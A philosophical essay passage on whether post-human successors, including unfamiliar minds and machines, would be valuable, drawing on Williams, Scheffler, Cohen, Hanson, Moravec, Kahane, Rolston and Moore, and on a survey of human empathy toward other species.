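*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post from the effective altruism community, bases the value of experiences entirely on how much they resemble human ones. It argues that we can't just count how often a being's goals are satisfied. Someone could label the two positions of an electrical switch "pleasure" and "pain", but nobody would think the switch was happy half the time.

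The switch example gives a good reason to require real feelings, but not to require *human* ones. A commenter imagines a species with no sense of humour. If it valued only experiences like its own, it would see no worth in laughter. By the same standard, aliens who couldn't suffer as we do would see nothing bad about human torture. The author replies that the humourless species would merely disagree with us, and that nobody could show it was objectively wrong. That may be so, but we are asking what humans value, and many humans would be troubled to learn that a creature was in agony, even if the agony was unlike any of theirs.

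The commenter prefers to use likeness as evidence of what a being experiences. If a rat's brain and behaviour resemble those of a happy human, we can be more confident that the rat is enjoying itself. On this view, unfamiliar minds are harder to judge but needn't be worth less. Suppose we think some strange beings have a 30 per cent chance of having lives as good as ours and would otherwise have no experiences. We should then expect each of their lives to have 30 per cent of the value of one of ours, and our estimate could rise to 100 per cent if we learned more. Someone who thinks likeness itself makes experiences valuable would still give these beings' experiences little weight, even after learning that they were happy.

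### Loyalty to humanity

Some philosophers think we are entitled to care more about humans without showing that humans have better minds. Bernard Williams gives the best-known defence of this view in *The Human Prejudice*. He thinks we need only claim that humans are important *to us*, and he denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans, or anyone else, could be important. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

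Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves usually invented further reasons, such as the supposed intellectual weakness of black people, whereas "it's a human being" seems to be reason enough to help someone. He also criticises the ideal of an observer who feels all the world's suffering equally. He thinks that if we took in that much suffering, we would find it unendurable and would annihilate the planet if we could.

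His example most relevant to successors involves benevolent, reasonable aliens who are better than us at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture is destabilising, so they offer to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects some humans to resist and to call on others to defend humanity. He thinks this would make sense as an ethical appeal, because loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already use.

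Peter Singer, whom Williams names as an opponent, defines speciesism as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. *Science and Speciesism* explains that critics of speciesism rely on the principle that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. On this principle, if an octopus and a human would suffer equally, their suffering counts equally. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, reports the philosopher Julian Savulescu's complaint that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is, since we don't choose our species any more than we choose our race.

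Being unchosen isn't enough to make a relationship irrelevant, since nobody chooses their parents either. A better reply for the impartialist is that rejecting human privilege doesn't require a cosmic point of view. According to *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, humans who take the side of other animals are also judging from a human point of view. Williams's attack on cosmic importance therefore shows that people can favour humans without believing that humans are cosmically important, but not that they *should* favour them.

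Part of Williams's defence also depends on there being no other beings who can ask us to justify ourselves. The only question about other animals is therefore how we should treat them. Intelligent octopuses or thinking machines could ask for a justification, and Williams accepts that their arrival would raise an entirely new question, although he thinks loyalty to humanity would still make sense.

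Even if we accept his defence, it gives us little reason to value our distant descendants. In a few million years they may belong to another species, and loyalty to *human beings* wouldn't automatically extend to them. Someone who felt that loyalty strongly might even regret that our line had changed so much.

In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2018) bases concern for the future on our attachments rather than on a duty to produce as much good as possible. We value many things that already exist, and valuing them involves wanting to preserve and sustain them. In a review of the book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves lists his four kinds of reasons for this concern as interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. We have reasons of interest because many of our activities would lose much of their point if humanity were about to end. For example, there would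 be little point in working on a cure that will take a century if there will be no patients when it is ready.

Scheffler says that what matters to us is the continuation of a "causal and temporal chain of generations". Crocker (2021) doubts that this familiar causal link matters so much. He argues that Scheffler's reasons would still apply if future people were connected to us in a very unfamiliar way.

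The octopuses help show which reasons depend on descent. A mathematician might hope that somebody will finish her proof, and octopuses who found her notebooks could do that. They could also learn to play Bach from our scores, which should please someone who mainly wants the music to survive. But they couldn't satisfy the mathematician's wish for humanity to survive, any more than a kind stranger could replace her sister. In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, a review of Scheffler's earlier book, Metz (2016) argues that attachment to humanity's future matters more here than contributing to it. If he is right, it wouldn't be enough for our work to be useful to somebody else.

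G. A. Cohen defended a related kind of conservatism. He thought we have reason to keep particular valuable things, and not only to maximise total value. We shouldn't destroy a good painting just because we could then make a slightly better one. People also become attached to things with no special merit. Cohen had an old eraser he had used since he became a lecturer, and he would have hated to lose it even if someone had offered him a perfect copy.

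If Cohen is right, we could agree that a successor civilisation would contain more value than ours and still be sorry that it had replaced us. So showing that a future would be better isn't enough to show that we would welcome it. But Cohen didn't think that existing things should always be preserved, and a large enough improvement could justify losing some of them. His argument also applies most clearly to what already exists, such as our languages and forests. It gives us little reason to favour descendants who kept none of these merely because they descended from us.

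### Whom do people care about now?

The argument about successors is a claim about present values, so it helps to know whom people care about now. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, ran an online survey using photographs of 52 species (humans, 46 other animals, four plants and a fungus). Each volunteer saw 22 pairs of photographs, with no information about the organisms. Some volunteers chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand better, and others chose the one whose life they would spare first if both were in danger of death.

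About 3,500 people took part. After removing unreliable raters, minors and people from outside Europe, the researchers analysed the answers of 2,347. They scored each species by how often people chose it when it appeared. Empathy scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.91, and compassion scores from 0.08 to 0.79. Both were lower for species whose ancestors separated from ours longer ago. Empathy scores stopped falling at a separation of around 611 million years (plus or minus roughly 90 million), and compassion scores at around 565 million.

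The two sets of scores were closely correlated (0.87), but people were much less willing to spare the tick, and much more willing to spare the oak, than we would expect from the empathy scores.

The researchers think these results mostly reflect how much an animal visibly resembles us, such as by having a recognisable head and front, rather than how closely it is related to us. Close relatives usually look more like us, so the two are hard to separate. Sea squirts help because they are more closely related to us than beetles are, but the adults have no obvious head. They received some of the lowest empathy scores of any animals in their broad group, about as low as those of much more distant relatives of ours. Starfish and their relatives, which evolved bodies without an obvious left and right, also scored low.

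The survey doesn't directly test whether descent from humans matters, because the other 51 species are all distant cousins of ours and none descends from us. If people respond to faces and bodies, they might feel little sympathy for a descendant who looked like a sea squirt and a great deal for an unrelated alien with big eyes.

The photographs also showed nothing of how the animals live. In a review of evidence on this bias, *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, Ragusa (2025) reports that people often feel more compassion when they learn about the intelligence of octopuses or the parental care of fish. So some of the preference that Miralles and colleagues measured may come from ignorance, and idealised values could be less partial than present ones. The sample was also entirely European, and the researchers say they would need to study other societies before generalising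 to all humans.

Even a worldwide survey couldn't settle what is worth valuing. People sympathise more easily with an animal that has a face, but an animal in pain doesn't suffer less because it lacks one. Surveys can help predict whether people today would like their successors, and this one suggests that appearance would make a considerable difference.

### Do we need people like us to protect what we value?

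Someone who doesn't value likeness for its own sake may still want future people to be like her. Hanson argues this in *Neo Social Darwinism*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose you want forests to be protected in 500 years. You will be dead, and the laws you pass may not last, so you need to promote something now that will last, or lead to other things that do, and that will still tend to protect forests. Natural selection, including the selection of cultures, is our main account of what lasts and why, so Hanson thinks it should guide your plans.

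If you care about forests, whatever combination of genes, upbringing and culture made you care might make future people care too, so the people most likely to protect forests later are people like you. Promoting the evolution of more such people is therefore a common way to promote what you value. Hanson considers alternatives, such as very long lives, durable objects and long-term contracts, but thinks they now have little influence over long periods. He counts founding a religion or a movement as part of cultural evolution rather than an alternative to it.

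This doesn't mean you should have as many children as possible. After ten generations your descendants will have very little of your DNA on average, and they may have grown up in a culture that cuts down every tree. A teacher with no children could do more for the forests by passing on her love of them to hundreds of pupils. Following Hanson's advice therefore requires knowing which kind of likeness makes people care about forests.

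It also depends on that likeness surviving competition. Hanson himself predicts that selection will eventually favour descendants who simply want more descendants, and who would protect forests only if doing so helped them reproduce. Promoting people like you may slow this change but not prevent it.

A commenter on the post objects that Hanson confuses how we arrive at moral beliefs with whether they are true. We learned physics through cultural evolution too, but the laws of physics don't depend on our culture. If morality doesn't depend on it either, very different beings might come to protect what we rightly value, and Hanson's strategy would be less important.

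People used earlier versions of social Darwinism to defend colonisation and forced sterilisation. Hanson says his version doesn't obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, since attackers risk retaliation and lose possible allies, but he can't guarantee that it never would. If likeness is only a means, though, we have no reason to favour people who share our ancestry over those who are more likely to promote what we care about. If we care about forests, for example, we have more reason to ally with a stranger who loves them than with a cousin who wants to burn them.

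### Can machines be our descendants?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and Hanson later borrowed the phrase "mind children". The computer scientist Lee Spector also counts artificial minds among our descendants. All three base this descent mainly on continuity of culture and projects, since machines have no human DNA. Moravec expected machines to take over our knowledge and carry it forward without us, much as an adopted child might take over the family business.

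Machines that learned from us might inherit some of our interests and ways of thinking. But they could also continue our science without sharing our reasons for doing it, or without feeling anything. Similarly, a company can outlive its founders by centuries while abandoning everything they cared about.

Calling machines our children may also suggest more similarity than we have reason to expect. A human baby has a brain much like its parents', so they can usually count on it to feel pain and to want company. A machine that turned the galaxy into paperclips would be as much our creation as one that wrote and enjoyed symphonies, so we can't assume a machine will be like us in these ways just because people built it.

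## Does the grandeur of evolution give reason to value what it produces?

At the end of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin found grandeur in a view of life in which "endless forms most beautiful and most wonderful" evolved from "so simple a beginning". Many people share his awe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the tree of life magnificent and even sacred, and the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that we have cause to give thanks for the processes that led to us. But the philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that evolution should inspire horror as well as awe, because quadrillions of animals suffered in the course of it.

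Darwin was describing what had already evolved, but his image also suggests an argument about the future. A process that turned single cells into whales and composers is so impressive, the argument goes, that we should want it to continue and should value whatever it makes next. Unlike the arguments from complexity and descent, this one doesn't require our successors to have any particular quality, since they would deserve our admiration simply because of how they arose.

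That is also its main weakness. Tapeworms and nightingales both come from more than 3 billion years of evolution, so if a grand history gave living things their value, tapeworms would be as valuable as nightingales. Someone who accepted this and valued every living thing for its place in that history would have no reason to expect future life to be more valuable than the life we have.

### Beauty, grandeur and good lives

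People who admire evolution may admire the beauty of what it produced, such as a peacock's tail. They may also admire the sublimity of the process, which is so vast and violent that it can frighten as well as delight us. Both the beauty and the sublimity are separate from how well the peacock lives.

When an earthquake struck Yosemite Valley in March 1872, the naturalist John Muir ran out of his cabin "both glad and frightened", shouting "A noble earthquake!", as Rolston recounts in *Disvalues in Nature*. An earthquake on a lifeless planet could be just as sublime without helping or harming anyone. Beautiful things don't need a sublime origin, either, since a snowflake can form in less than an hour.

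Beauty and grandeur can also accompany terrible suffering without relieving it. Rolston calls the wolf one of the most handsome animals on Earth, and describes how wolves may start eating a deer from behind while it is still alive. If the deer escapes, it may die slowly of its wounds.

A life can go well without beauty or grandeur, and the grandeur of a creature's origins doesn't seem to affect how much its welfare matters. If a freak laboratory accident assembled a scruffy pigeon with the same brain and feelings as any other pigeon, it would have no evolutionary history. It would still enjoy dozing in the sun just as much, and it would be just as wrong to break its wing.

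Rolston thinks we shouldn't judge wild nature by moral standards, because it contains no moral agents. He would rather ask how well it produces things such as diversity and complexity. He is right that we can't blame a wolf for hunting, but pain can be bad for an animal even when nobody is to blame for it, just as toothache is bad for us. An aesthetic judgement of nature concerns how it strikes an onlooker, whereas a moral one must also take account of what happens to the animals, so a hunt can be splendid to watch even if it is bad that it happened.

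### Was all the suffering worth it?

Darwin felt this conflict himself. In 1856, three years before he published the *Origin*, he told the botanist Joseph Hooker that a devil's chaplain could write a book about how wasteful, bungling and "horridly cruel" nature is. The letter, which the Darwin Correspondence Project has published, had just discussed pollen and whether comb jellies take in sperm through their mouths, so Darwin was thinking about waste at least as much as cruelty.

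Waste in nature doesn't always cause suffering. An oak produces far more acorns than it needs to replace itself, and Rolston points out that squirrels, jays and bears eat the rest. But many animals also produce far more young than can survive, and some of those young can feel.

Kahane bases much of his case for horror on these surplus young. In species that have huge numbers of offspring and invest little in each, typically only about one offspring lives long enough to breed, and in many such species more than 90 per cent die early. Kahane doesn't think early death itself adds anything bad to the world, since it mainly deprives an animal of good things it would have had. But an animal that starves within days of hatching has had little chance to enjoy anything that could make up for its pain. Suppose 1,000 fish hatch, two survive to breed, and each of the others has one unit more suffering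 than pleasure. The two survivors would each need 499 units of net pleasure to balance that suffering.

Evolutionary Pessimism is Kahane's name for the view that the history of evolution on Earth has been bad overall. He thinks the case for it is nearly conclusive if fish are sentient, but somewhat weaker if only mammals are.

Rolston is more hopeful. He argues that natural selection tends to remove useless pain, because animals that suffer constantly for no purpose do worse than their rivals. This is plausible for pain that affects how many young an animal has. But Kahane points out that the pain of dying usually doesn't, since an animal in a predator's jaws is unlikely to breed again however it feels. Rolston also thinks that simpler animals feel pain less intensely than we do. If so, Kahane's total would shrink, but it could still be negative, because those animals might feel pleasure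 less intensely too.

Kahane then asks whether humans have made up for all this suffering. If only pleasure and pain count, there have been far too few human lives to outweigh so much animal pain, even if those lives have been good on the whole. If art, knowledge and friendship are worth much more than simple pleasures, they might eventually outweigh it, but he doubts that they have yet. He finds it hard to believe that the first handprint on a cave wall made up for hundreds of millions of years of suffering. The final balance therefore depends on the future, and Kahane says we don't know whether that will be a utopia, a dystopia or something in between.

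On Kahane's account, we can't tell whether evolution's past was worth it until we know how the future goes. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that the past can reassure us about the future.

Besides a good balance, Kahane requires that there was no realistic way to get comparable goods without comparable evils, a condition he adapts from Bernard Williams's discussion of Nietzsche. If you reach the platform just as your train leaves, you regret missing it because you so nearly caught it. It makes much less sense to regret the absence of something that was never a realistic possibility.

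Kahane thinks history could hardly have been gentler and still produced intelligent life. If the asteroid had missed, the dinosaurs might have survived, but mammals like us might never have evolved. A different course of evolution would have produced different animals, and they would also have competed and starved. The only way to avoid vast suffering was for no sentient life to evolve, and Kahane assumes that a world without sentience contains nothing of value. He concludes that we can regard the suffering as a necessary evil, as long as there is a decent chance that the overall balance will be good. This conclusion makes him uncomfortable, and he admits that he struggles with the question of whether we would accept a thousand-year Reich that murdered billions of people if a glorious future depended on it.

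Even this defence doesn't imply that evolution produces the best beings it could. Kahane suspects that it could have produced intelligent beings who were nicer and smarter than us, or had a brighter future. He thinks that, from an impartial point of view, we should probably regret the path evolution took. But he thinks we may still prefer the path that led to us, just as people needn't regret that their parents didn't have better children.

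The defence also applies only to suffering that nobody could realistically have avoided. Kahane says that even if evolution was worth the suffering, it doesn't follow that anyone would have been permitted to cause such a process on purpose. If our descendants could flourish without another hundred million years of starvation and predation, that suffering wouldn't be necessary.

The past balance also doesn't determine whether life should continue. That depends on whether continuing would add value or subtract it. Suppose the balance is −100 and continuing would add 20. The total would rise to −80, so it would be better to go on than to stop. If continuing would instead subtract 20, it would be better to stop, even if the past balance were +100.

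### Does grandeur need a spectator?

Kahane assumes that value requires sentience. If he is right, and fish were the first animals to feel anything, about 480 million years ago, then evolution produced nothing of value for roughly six-sevenths of its history, except as preparation for what came later. Anyone who thinks the grandeur Darwin saw in evolution is valuable in itself must reject Kahane's assumption.

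G. E. Moore argued against a similar assumption in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had claimed that nobody would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature if no human could possibly contemplate it. Moore asked his readers to imagine the most beautiful world they could, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and then the ugliest, a single heap of filth. No human could ever live in or see either world. Moore still thought it was better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one. He even thought we would have a duty to produce it if we could achieve nothing better, though he added that in any real choice some effects on conscious beings would matter more than mere beauty.

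According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, this was one of the book's most contested claims in the years after it appeared. One reason to doubt it is that we can't picture the two worlds without becoming spectators. We imagine how the sunset would look and how the filth would smell, so our preference may show only which world we would rather visit. Another reason is that Moore defined beauty as that which it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration, so a world could be beautiful without having any value when nobody is there to contemplate it.

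Some environmental philosophers still hold that features of nature can have value even if no one is aware of them. But Moore himself moved away from this view. In "The Ideal", a later chapter of the same book, he agreed with Sidgwick that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty. In his later book *Ethics*, he implicitly denied that beauty has any value on its own.

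Moore did think that admiring a real landscape that causes your experience is much better than admiring an imaginary one, and that the difference is greater than the value of the landscape alone. For illustration, if the admiration and the landscape are worth 3 and 0.1 by themselves, and combining them adds another 6.9, the total is 10 while someone is admiring the landscape. After the last observer dies, only the landscape's 0.1 remains.

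In a society without conscious beings, like the one Bostrom describes, machines that feel nothing might build magnificent structures around every star in the galaxy. We can admire this future now only by imagining it, because a future event can't cause our present experience. When it arrived, its magnificence would have very little value on the view Moore took in *Principia Ethica*, and none on Kahane's. Even someone who shares Moore's preference for the beautiful world would have little reason to welcome these machines if they replaced people who could have enjoyed that magnificence.

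A defender might reply that such a future could contain kinds of value we can't imagine. Moore accepted that the best possible state of things might consist entirely of qualities unknown to us. But he thought nobody was entitled to assert that it does, because we can't compare the values of things unless we can bring them to mind.

### Should the river of life flow on?

Moore's worlds have no history, but people may value nature partly for its long history. If a developer felled a thousand-year-old forest and planted an exact replica, many people would think the replica was worth less. People also give money to protect wild places they will never visit.

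Rolston (1981), in *The River of Life*, offers a reason to value the continuation of life itself. He compares life to a river that flows through individuals and outlasts them, and he holds that it "ought to flow on." If the river's length so far circled the globe, humans would have travelled only halfway across a county, and one person would travel a couple of steps. We receive genes, languages and sciences from people upstream and pass them on. Rolston thinks it is a mistake to regard future people as strangers who may never exist, because we already carry their future in us.

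He admits that few people can explain how to get from the fact to the obligation, but he thinks the step is easier here than anywhere else, because most of us are already glad to be alive and want to pass life on. For example, a farmer who conserves soil for her grandchildren doesn't need an argument that their harvests matter.

Rolston acknowledges that some people, such as early Indian Buddhists and modern nihilists, see mainly suffering in the river of life. He answers that suffering takes on meaning when we insist on carrying life forward, and that the real tragedy would be to fail to pass it on. This might console a woman who has suffered for her children. But a fish that starves on its third day can't find meaning in anything, and the survival of its species doesn't make its life any better.

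Even if the continuation of life is good, it can't be all that matters. Life would continue if only bacteria survived for the next billion years, but most people would think we had failed to pass on what was most worth keeping. Rolston seems to agree, since he says he isn't endorsing everything life does and that people have a duty to pass on what they most cherish. That duty gives us a reason to care how life develops, but we are still free to dislike the outcome.

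A process can be valuable without being good for the animals in it. *Disvalues in Nature* reports that when bighorn sheep in Yellowstone caught pinkeye, park officials did not intervene, and half the herd died. A vet could have treated the disease. Rolston defends the decision because the survivors were stronger and wilder than they would have been with treatment, though he accepts that doctors should treat children with the same disease. The officials had a reason to let a wild process continue, and people who love wilderness may share it, but it wasn't a reason to expect the sheep's lives to go well. Even if our successors arise from an equally magnificent process, we still won't know whether their lives will be good for them.
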